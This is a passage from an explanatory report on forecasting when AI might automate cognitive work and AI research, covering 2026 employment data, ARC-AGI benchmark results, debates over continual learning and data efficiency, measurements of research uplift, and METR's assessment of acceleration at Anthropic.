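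This is a good answer for an AI that can do the whole job. Until such an AI exists, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument, because a company using an AI that does nine tasks out of ten has to reorganize the work around the tenth. Customers have adopted AI quickly by historical standards, judging by $100 billion in revenue less than four years after ChatGPT. But buying a subscription is much easier than reorganizing a firm.

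### Employment and productivity in 2026

So far AI's effects on jobs are small and fall mostly on the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but total employment had not clearly fallen. AI may not be the only cause, since Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

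Freelancers can lose work faster than employees because nobody has to dismiss them. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7 percent in the most exposed categories. It also reports that hourly rates became a better predictor of who got hired, while education and client ratings became less predictive. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours on AI-related projects, so some of the demand has moved rather than disappeared.

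Productivity figures are even less informative. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. A large effect from AI would be surprising at this stage. At the end of 2025, AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks. If those tasks took up 5.7 percent of hours and AI saved 30 percent of the time spent on them, output per hour would be about 1.7 percent higher. Spread over three years, that is around 0.6 percentage points a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

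This evidence counts against predictions of mass unemployment among office workers by now, and somewhat against predictions of no effect. It doesn't help a forecaster choose among the forecasts of Acemoglu, Erdil and the AI Futures Project, because all three are compatible with small effects in 2026. A forecast of TED-AI by 2030 doesn't require large layoffs beforehand, since AI companies could automate their own research while the rest of the economy changed little.

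Test scores and employment together would be more informative than either alone. If AI completed 90 percent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index and companies still employed as many designers and video editors several years later, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. If scores stalled at 30 percent, that would support Erdil's view that AI is a long way from having the necessary abilities.

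## Whether today's methods are enough

Erdil's view that AI still lacks basic abilities raises the question of whether more of the same training would supply them. Companies build today's leading systems by training a large neural network to predict text and other data, then using reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems. If this method can lead to an AI that does all cognitive work, forecasters only have to estimate how long that will take. Otherwise, someone has to invent another method first, which could take three years or fifty. Much of the probability that forecasters place on dates after 2040 reflects the possibility that a new method is needed.

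### What may be missing

AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, published a survey in March 2025 in which 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part, about two thirds of them academics.

The 76 percent figure is limited evidence. Someone could give that answer and still expect a colleague to find the missing piece within five years. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. For example, only 31 percent chose AI with a physical body, and AAAI warned that this group was self-selected. At the time, companies had only just begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and some respondents may not have counted this as scaling up a current approach.

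François Chollet has the most developed account of what scaling leaves out. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Enough training data can make a system skilled at almost any one task, so a long list of skills doesn't show how it would handle a task it wasn't trained for. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, which people can solve without training, to test this. The winner of the 2025 contest solved only 24 percent of the second, harder set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that contest, concludes that leading models still reasoned well only where their training had covered the necessary knowledge.

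The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument about jobs in June 2025. He argued that employees are useful largely because they pick up context and learn from their mistakes over months, while a language model starts each session much as it started the last. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one a page of notes. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn office work on the job as easily as a person does.

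Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who both won the Turing Award for work on machine learning, object to what the models learn from. LeCun wants AI to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, also thinks AI needs a more structured understanding of the world, according to IBM's *Beyond big models*. Sutton argues that a model trained on text learns what people would say but never finds out what would happen. He and David Silver proposed in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI should learn continuously from its own actions and their results. Reinforcement learning already lets models learn from the results of their actions, but companies mostly do it before release, and a model's weights normally stay fixed once customers are using it.

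LeCun has also argued that language models can't be reliable over long answers, but newer models have weakened his argument. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so if each token has a chance e of sending the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1 percent, that probability is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000. This calculation assumes that a model can't correct an earlier mistake, but reasoning models do, and they often give better answers after writing tens of thousands of tokens.

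### Limits that have fallen

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, listed past predictions of limits to what language models could achieve in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. Critics had expected models to learn grammar but never meaning, and then to write sensible sentences but never a sensible paragraph. Later they expected the training data to run out, or said the models couldn't reason. Amodei said that each time, either more scale or some way around the problem had been enough.

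Kokotajlo makes the same argument in the AI Futures Project's forecast of December 2025, where he says he is "very unimpressed" by the debate about limits. The record since then supports him. In early 2025 Todd predicted that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: initial training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the software that lets models act as agents. All four were still working in October 2026.

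The fact that AI has overcome several limits is only moderate evidence that it will overcome the next one, because the easiest limits presumably fall first. Kokotajlo himself takes two of the remaining limits seriously: continual learning, meaning that an AI keeps improving as it works, and data efficiency, or how much an AI learns from each example. He wouldn't be very surprised if AI had covered only a small part of the distance to human level in both, though he also thinks human level could be a few years away.

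He suggests that AI companies may be able to work around both gaps. Thousands of copies of a model do similar work for different customers, so a company could pool what the copies learn, even if each one learns slowly. An AI could also keep large files of notes, and its developer could regularly update its weights or quickly build a practice environment for a new job. So the two sides disagree partly about whether AI has to learn as people do or whether a clumsier substitute would be enough.

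### Learning while playing

ARC-AGI-3 tests a small version of learning on the job. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the AI has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games to see how fast people learn them. The AI's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it needs compared with those people.

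When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). The May scores are in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the summer scores are in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The latest scores are in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

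| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | With the company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. OpenAI's memory features also preserve its reasoning between moves and compress long histories. These features affect scores more than reasoning effort does. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent with them and reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7 percent without them at full effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, using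 the same features, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

Much cheaper systems can do this too. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard. The model's weights were not trained on the test games. Instead, the agent saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files that it read again later.

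These results weaken the saxophone comparison, at least for tasks that last a few hours. Notes are enough for such tasks if the model writes them well and reads them quickly. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, but with the memory features GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels. Some of the rise in scores may come from companies training their models on similar games, since ARC Prize publishes examples but keeps the scored games private.

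The games have fixed rules and a definite end, while an employee's knowledge builds up over years and may be hard to write down. A better test would give people and AI the same work and compare how quickly each improves with time. On RE-Bench in 2024, METR found that the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. The agents started faster but gained little from the extra time. Kokotajlo wants to see the same comparison for newer models, and thinks it could change his forecast a lot in either direction.

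### Learning from less data

A child has heard about 100 million words by the early teens. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many. This comparison is the usual argument that AI learns inefficiently, but it leaves out what children see. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to around 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than the text used to train Llama 3. But children born blind also learn to talk, so visual data can't fully explain why children need so many fewer words.

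Researchers can test data efficiency by training a model from scratch on very little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small neural network on only about a thousand ARC puzzles, with no text from the internet. The run took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the network solved 44 percent of the first puzzle set but only 7 percent of the second. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69 percent on the second set. The two results may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that small models are learning more from limited data. The contest winner, who had no such restriction, reached 91.25 percent.

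ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience an already trained AI needs to learn something new, and by that measure the best models are now more efficient than people. This is closer to what an employer cares about, because an employer has no reason to mind that the AI was first trained on trillions of words. Learning from scratch matters more for skills with little recorded data, such as running a company for ten years, because a developer can't collect a million examples of that.

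AI without neural networks can also learn from little data. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system that searches for short programs explaining each puzzle. It solved 13.33 percent of the public test puzzles in the second ARC set, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that won the contest in 2025, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. These results support combining the two approaches more than replacing neural networks, and Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

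Some of that mixture has already appeared inside the leading models. While playing ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra invented its own algebraic shorthand for each game's objects and rules. Gary Marcus, who has argued for symbolic models of the world for years, calls this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He may well have been right that AI needed such models, but it matters more to forecasters that a neural network produced them, because nobody had to wait for a separate symbolic approach to mature.

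### The same model at work

Marcus also predicted that GPT-6 Astra would have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, and this has held up well. The model scored 99.9 percent on the games, but when Epoch AI tried it on its staff's tasks in October, none of the work it produced was acceptable.

Hong and colleagues found that models did worst where they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. When they gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's house style and asked for a graphic, it crammed in far too much information. A new designer would probably have learned the style from the same examples. The model's failure looks like the gap Patel described, although it could also be a lack of taste that has little to do with learning.

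The comparison with ARC-AGI-3 suggests that AI learns quickly when it can see the immediate effects of its actions. The games show what each move does, though seldom whether it brought the player closer to the goal. When an AI makes a chart, nobody tells it that the chart is cluttered until the work is finished. If this lack of feedback is the main difficulty, companies might fix it with better feedback and more practice, without a new kind of AI. If models fail even after a manager has corrected them twenty times, the doubters' case is much stronger. Epoch graded finished work and didn't test this.

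AI has made some progress toward automating cognitive work. When Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tried the newest Claude model and called it "almost" AGI, counting only intellectual tasks done with a computer. He excluded most actual jobs from that judgment, and still found the model well behind people on parts of many tasks.

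### Putting the doubt into numbers

Forecasters can include this doubt most directly by stating a probability that today's methods will stall, then revising it as results come in. Suppose that in March 2026 a forecaster put the chance of a stall at 40 percent. If they think the later ARC-AGI-3 scores are three times as likely if today's methods are enough as if they stall, that chance falls to 18 percent. If they also think Epoch's results are twice as likely if the methods stall, it rises to 31 percent.

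The AI Futures Project offers a rule of thumb for people without a view on the technology, which is that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In a common version of the rule, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t years. METR's trend goes back to GPT-2 in early 2019, so under this formula it would have roughly a 70 percent chance of lasting through 2029 and an even chance of lasting until late 2034. The trend could also end because progress speeds up, not only because it stalls.

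Kokotajlo also considered giving new methods a fixed chance each year of changing the trend's slope. One could base that chance on history. Counting the transformer in 2017 and the reasoning models of 2024 as the two big changes since 2012 gives one every seven years. The wait then depends on how many such ideas are missing:

| What AI still needs | Median wait | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One new idea | 5 years | 16 years |
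| Two, which researchers can look for at the same time | 9 years | 21 years |
| Two, where the second builds on the first | 12 years | 27 years |

The seven-year figure is a guess. Far more people work on AI now than in 2012, which should shorten the wait for the next big idea, but that idea may not be the one AI needs. The number of missing ideas matters as much as how often they arrive, yet people who doubt that today's methods are enough rarely give a number. Someone who thinks AI needs separate advances in continual learning, modeling the world and data efficiency should expect a much later date than someone who thinks these are all the same problem.

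The yearly chance of AGI may also fall. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, explains that spending on computing probably can't keep growing at the recent rate beyond about 2030, since a trillion-dollar cluster would be close to the most the US economy could sustain. If the chance is 15 percent a year through 2030 and 4 percent a year after that, the median is early 2032 and the 90th percentile is 2071. If it stayed at 15 percent, they would be 2031 and 2041. The drop therefore delays the median by less than a year and the 90th percentile by 30 years.

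A third method is to move the late end of a model's forecast even later, as Lifland did with his 90th percentile. But other people can't tell what evidence would move that date earlier again, so a stated probability that progress will stall is easier to argue with.

### Whether AI could find what it lacks

Kokotajlo also replies to the doubters that today's methods may only have to automate AI research. Research at an AI company consists largely of programming and running experiments, and he thinks much larger versions of current systems could do all or almost all of it without learning as people do. Research would then go much faster and soon lead to new methods, including continual learning. On this view, automation could arrive sooner than the doubters expect even if they are right that today's methods lack something.

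If Kokotajlo is right, other technical routes are unlikely to make up for a stall in today's methods. Suppose today's methods have a 60 percent chance of success by 2035 and a new method has a 50 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 20 percent. But suppose the new method succeeds in 75 percent of the cases where today's methods succeed, because AI helps to find it, and in only 12.5 percent of the others. Its overall chance is still 50 percent, but the chance that both fail rises to 35 percent. A forecaster who accepts his claim should therefore expect earlier dates if today's methods can automate research, and should not count on a new method arriving soon if they can't.

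The main argument against the claim is again that computing power for experiments is scarce. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study that found the biggest past advances in algorithms depended on large increases in computing power, both to develop them and to show that they worked. She also notes that different people have often made the same discovery at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. That suggests discoveries depend on what is already known, so extra thinkers might make each one happen only a little sooner.

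It is also unclear whether AI can choose what to investigate. Hong and colleagues found that models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. The models' success in mathematics is some evidence for Kokotajlo's view, because proving the Riemann hypothesis took more than recalling known results. But according to Faisal, the ARC Prize team describes that achievement as working exhaustively through problems that people had already stated formally. The question of how a network can keep learning without forgetting has not been stated formally. The ARC Prize Foundation plans an early 2027 release of ARC-AGI-4, which should test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

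Data efficiency may be the best place to check Kokotajlo's claim, because the shortage of computing power would hardly limit experiments there. One of Vakde's training runs costs 67 cents, so a million would cost $670,000, a small sum for a leading AI company. If automated researchers found a method that clearly beat the best human designs on such tests, and it also worked in a large model, that would strongly support the claim. If they ran millions of experiments and data efficiency improved no faster than before, or the improvements disappeared at larger scale, then automating research would probably not be enough to supply what is missing.

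## Forecasting from the measured speed-up of AI research

If today's methods are on course to automate AI research, they should already be speeding it up, and the size of the speed-up should give some idea of how far they are from automating it. Forecasters use the term "uplift" for the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or team's work. With an uplift of 2, someone can finish a day's work in half a day. Between 2025 and late 2026, estimates of uplift ranged from slightly below 1, meaning AI slowed people down, to about 12.

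### Why measurements of uplift disagree

The lowest figure came from a controlled trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR asked 16 developers for 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, an uplift of 0.84. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

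METR's follow-up study, from February 2026, measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. Lifland and colleagues explain that METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that would sometimes require them to work without it. The problem gets worse as AI improves. If half of all developers have an uplift of 3 and don't join, and the other half have an uplift of 1.1, the study will measure 1.1.

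One solution is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. That is a big gain for models released four months apart. But the study covered only one task, of a kind that suits AI because a computer can time the result, and it didn't compare either group with people who had no AI.

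AI companies also ask their staff how much AI increases their productivity, and in April 2026 the average answer at Anthropic was a 4x uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. Staff who answered "4" may have been thinking only of the tasks they give to AI.

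In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, which the company had used to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that its own research had shown that such answers can be badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but more output isn't the same as more progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argued that if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, an eightfold increase still implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagreed.

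### Three numbers and a date

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues turned uplift into a forecast for an Automated Coder (AC). They assumed that the excess of uplift over 1, which is what AI adds, doubles at regular intervals. The wait is then

doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 for coding, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the point when AI can replace the programmers. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

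| Change | Date for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2, the top of METR's February range | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | March 2030 |
| Uplift at AC is 32 | September 2028 |

The last row shows why the group prefers this method to time horizons. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, makes the forecast less than four months later. The time horizon an AC needs is far less certain than the required uplift.

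The doubling time is harder to justify. The figure from Anthropic's staff surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so its excess over 1 had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview had been well above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again after talking to colleagues who felt that growth was slower. The doubling time is still correct if staff always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, but it is too short if they exaggerate more now because they have become more excited about AI since the first survey.

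The group could also set the AC date by extrapolating the trend in time horizons or in AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found "somewhat encouraging". But they remained uncertain, with 90th percentiles for an AC ranging from April 2030 to October 2070.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Better evidence came three months later, on November 5, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

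The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR settled on roughly 2 but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

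METR was confident that Anthropic's computing power for training hadn't started growing faster, so the extra speed must have come from elsewhere. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic, such as a shortage of computing power or data. But METR also found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

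Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it didn't want to help its competitors. The redactions include the reasons for the 80 percent guess. The public is left with a graph of test scores and METR's statement that the redacted evidence supports the same conclusion.

There is some reason to trust METR's account over Anthropic's. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*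 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Coding, research labor and overall progress

A twofold speed-up of overall progress is a much bigger change than a twofold increase in programmers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from the overall speed-up to the increase in programmers' productivity.

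Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so algorithms must have improved at more than twice the old rate to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates that the required rate is two to three times the old one. The growth rates for 2020 to 2025 in Epoch AI's data (3.6-fold a year for compute and 3.0-fold for algorithms) imply 3.2 times.

Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, the uplift to labor must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times implies an uplift of 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace takes ever more labor. Cotra therefore roughly estimates that the uplift to research labor today is 10 times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of 12 times.

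The same calculation shows how surprising METR's result was. If labor uplift had been 2, algorithms would have improved 1.4 times as fast as before, and overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2 was for coding alone, and the uplift for research as a whole is presumably lower, since AI helps less with the other parts of research.

An uplift of 10 is also hard to believe because, by Amdahl's law, AI would have to save 90 percent of researchers' total working time, including the time they spend choosing experiments and interpreting results. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI still can't make major contributions on its own to the core of the work. The staff's figure of 12 is similar, but it is weak support given what METR had said about such surveys in May. Either AI is already far more useful inside Anthropic than its performance elsewhere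 suggests, or something else caused much of the acceleration.

### How the forecasts moved

On November 10, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts and estimated that METR's report implied a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone (adding 80 percent of the excess of 0.9 to 1 gives about the same figure). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. They had also judged in August that events were moving more slowly than in *AI 2027*, but by this measure events were now five months ahead of it.

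Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. All of the forecasters now expected one in 2027, and they gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
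| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method runs the simulation many times and discards every run in which AI isn't speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. The surviving runs have a median of February 2027, which is probably the least reliable date in the table. So few runs match reality that the equations may well be wrong, in which case the survivors match by accident. The group looked for what had gone wrong in its model but reached no firm conclusion. Requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well gave a later date, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than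 in most of the surviving runs.

Cotra's own extrapolation is even faster. She writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. As a toy calculation of how that could happen, suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again after each further year's worth of progress, where a year's worth is what the old pace produced in a year. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the infinite series adds up to one year. But Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress while its pace doubled once. If each doubling takes two years' worth, the series adds up to two years, and the acceleration may stop early if experiments become the constraint.

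In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) took METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, since AI is both better at research and improving faster than he had thought. He took it as only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up shows that extra labor can help even when computing power is scarce, but computing power could still become the limit at a fourfold or tenfold speed-up.

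### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but a company also uses computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × experiments^0.45. If experiments grew in step with labor, labor accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up in software. AI's labor would then be responsible for 55 percent of METR's 80 percent, or 44 percent of the acceleration.

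This would also make the uplift easier to believe, because a 2.5-fold speed-up in software needs a labor uplift of only 2.5 if experiments grow in step, compared with 5.3 if they stay on their old trend. Anthropic's spending loosely fits the argument. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that total includes serving customers, so it doesn't show how much went to experiments. If Tadepalli is right, AI may still be the reason Anthropic bought the chips, but further acceleration will cost money and can't compound as quickly as it could through software alone.

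In a comment on METR's report, posted in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation that hardly involves AI assistance. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents for that because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor a year later.

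That fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and it counts against the view that AI is now doubling the pace of the whole field. METR suggested two other explanations for the gap, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. It also accepts that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. The dispute is about why Anthropic is still improving quickly a year later, and most of the evidence on that is redacted.

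A third possibility is that the measured speed-up reflects a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors, perhaps because it was a larger model, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warns that progress after it could fall back toward the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models are not. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the data still fitted a pace 1.63 times the old one, which is a smaller speed-up than 1.9 and well within the range METR had allowed for.

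### What agreement between methods is worth

The August methods agreed on the date for an AC, and most of the November methods agree on 2027 for a SAR. If the methods' errors were independent, this agreement would be strong evidence for those dates. Suppose each of three methods is typically wrong by 18 months. With independent errors, their average would typically be wrong by about 10 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by about 17 months, so using all three is barely more accurate than using one.

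The correlation between the methods is probably high. The same few people chose the inputs for all three August methods and knew roughly what date each method would give. Time horizons, uplift and revenue are also all growing because models have been improving quickly, so a chip shortage that slowed this improvement would make all three forecasts too early. Most of the November methods use data from one company, and two of them take METR's estimate as an input. Mowshowitz quotes Todd, who used Anthropic's figures on the share of research that AI does to forecast near-full automation by the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues used the same figures, so Todd's forecast is not independent of theirs.

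Although three methods had pointed to similar dates in August, the forecasts moved by more than a year three months later, largely because of METR's report on a single company.

The closest thing to evidence from outside Anthropic is METR's estimate of 1.4, which covers models from all developers and points to a much smaller speed-up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measurements for tracking AI development inside leading companies, including how much of the research AI does. The same measurements from a second company would test the 2027 dates better than another extrapolation from Anthropic's figures.

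### Deliberate slowdowns

All of these dates assume that nobody slows AI development on purpose. That assumption became less safe in 2026. Chan and Huamani report that in September Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

If only one company paused its large training runs, this would probably delay automation by much less than the length of the pause. Competitors would keep training large models, and the company could keep testing ideas on small models and apply what it learned to its next large one.

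An industry-wide pause would have a much larger effect, and none of the methods in this section can estimate how likely one is. The chance of a pause also depends on the forecasts, because evidence that automation may be close gives companies and governments a reason to act. For example, new evidence might raise the chance of TED-AI before 2028 from 15 to 50 percent if there is no slowdown. As a result, the chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent this might also rise, from 5 to 30 percent. The overall chance of TED-AI before 2028 would then rise by 21 points, from 14 to 35 percent. A forecaster who reports only the no-slowdown figures would show a rise of 35 points.
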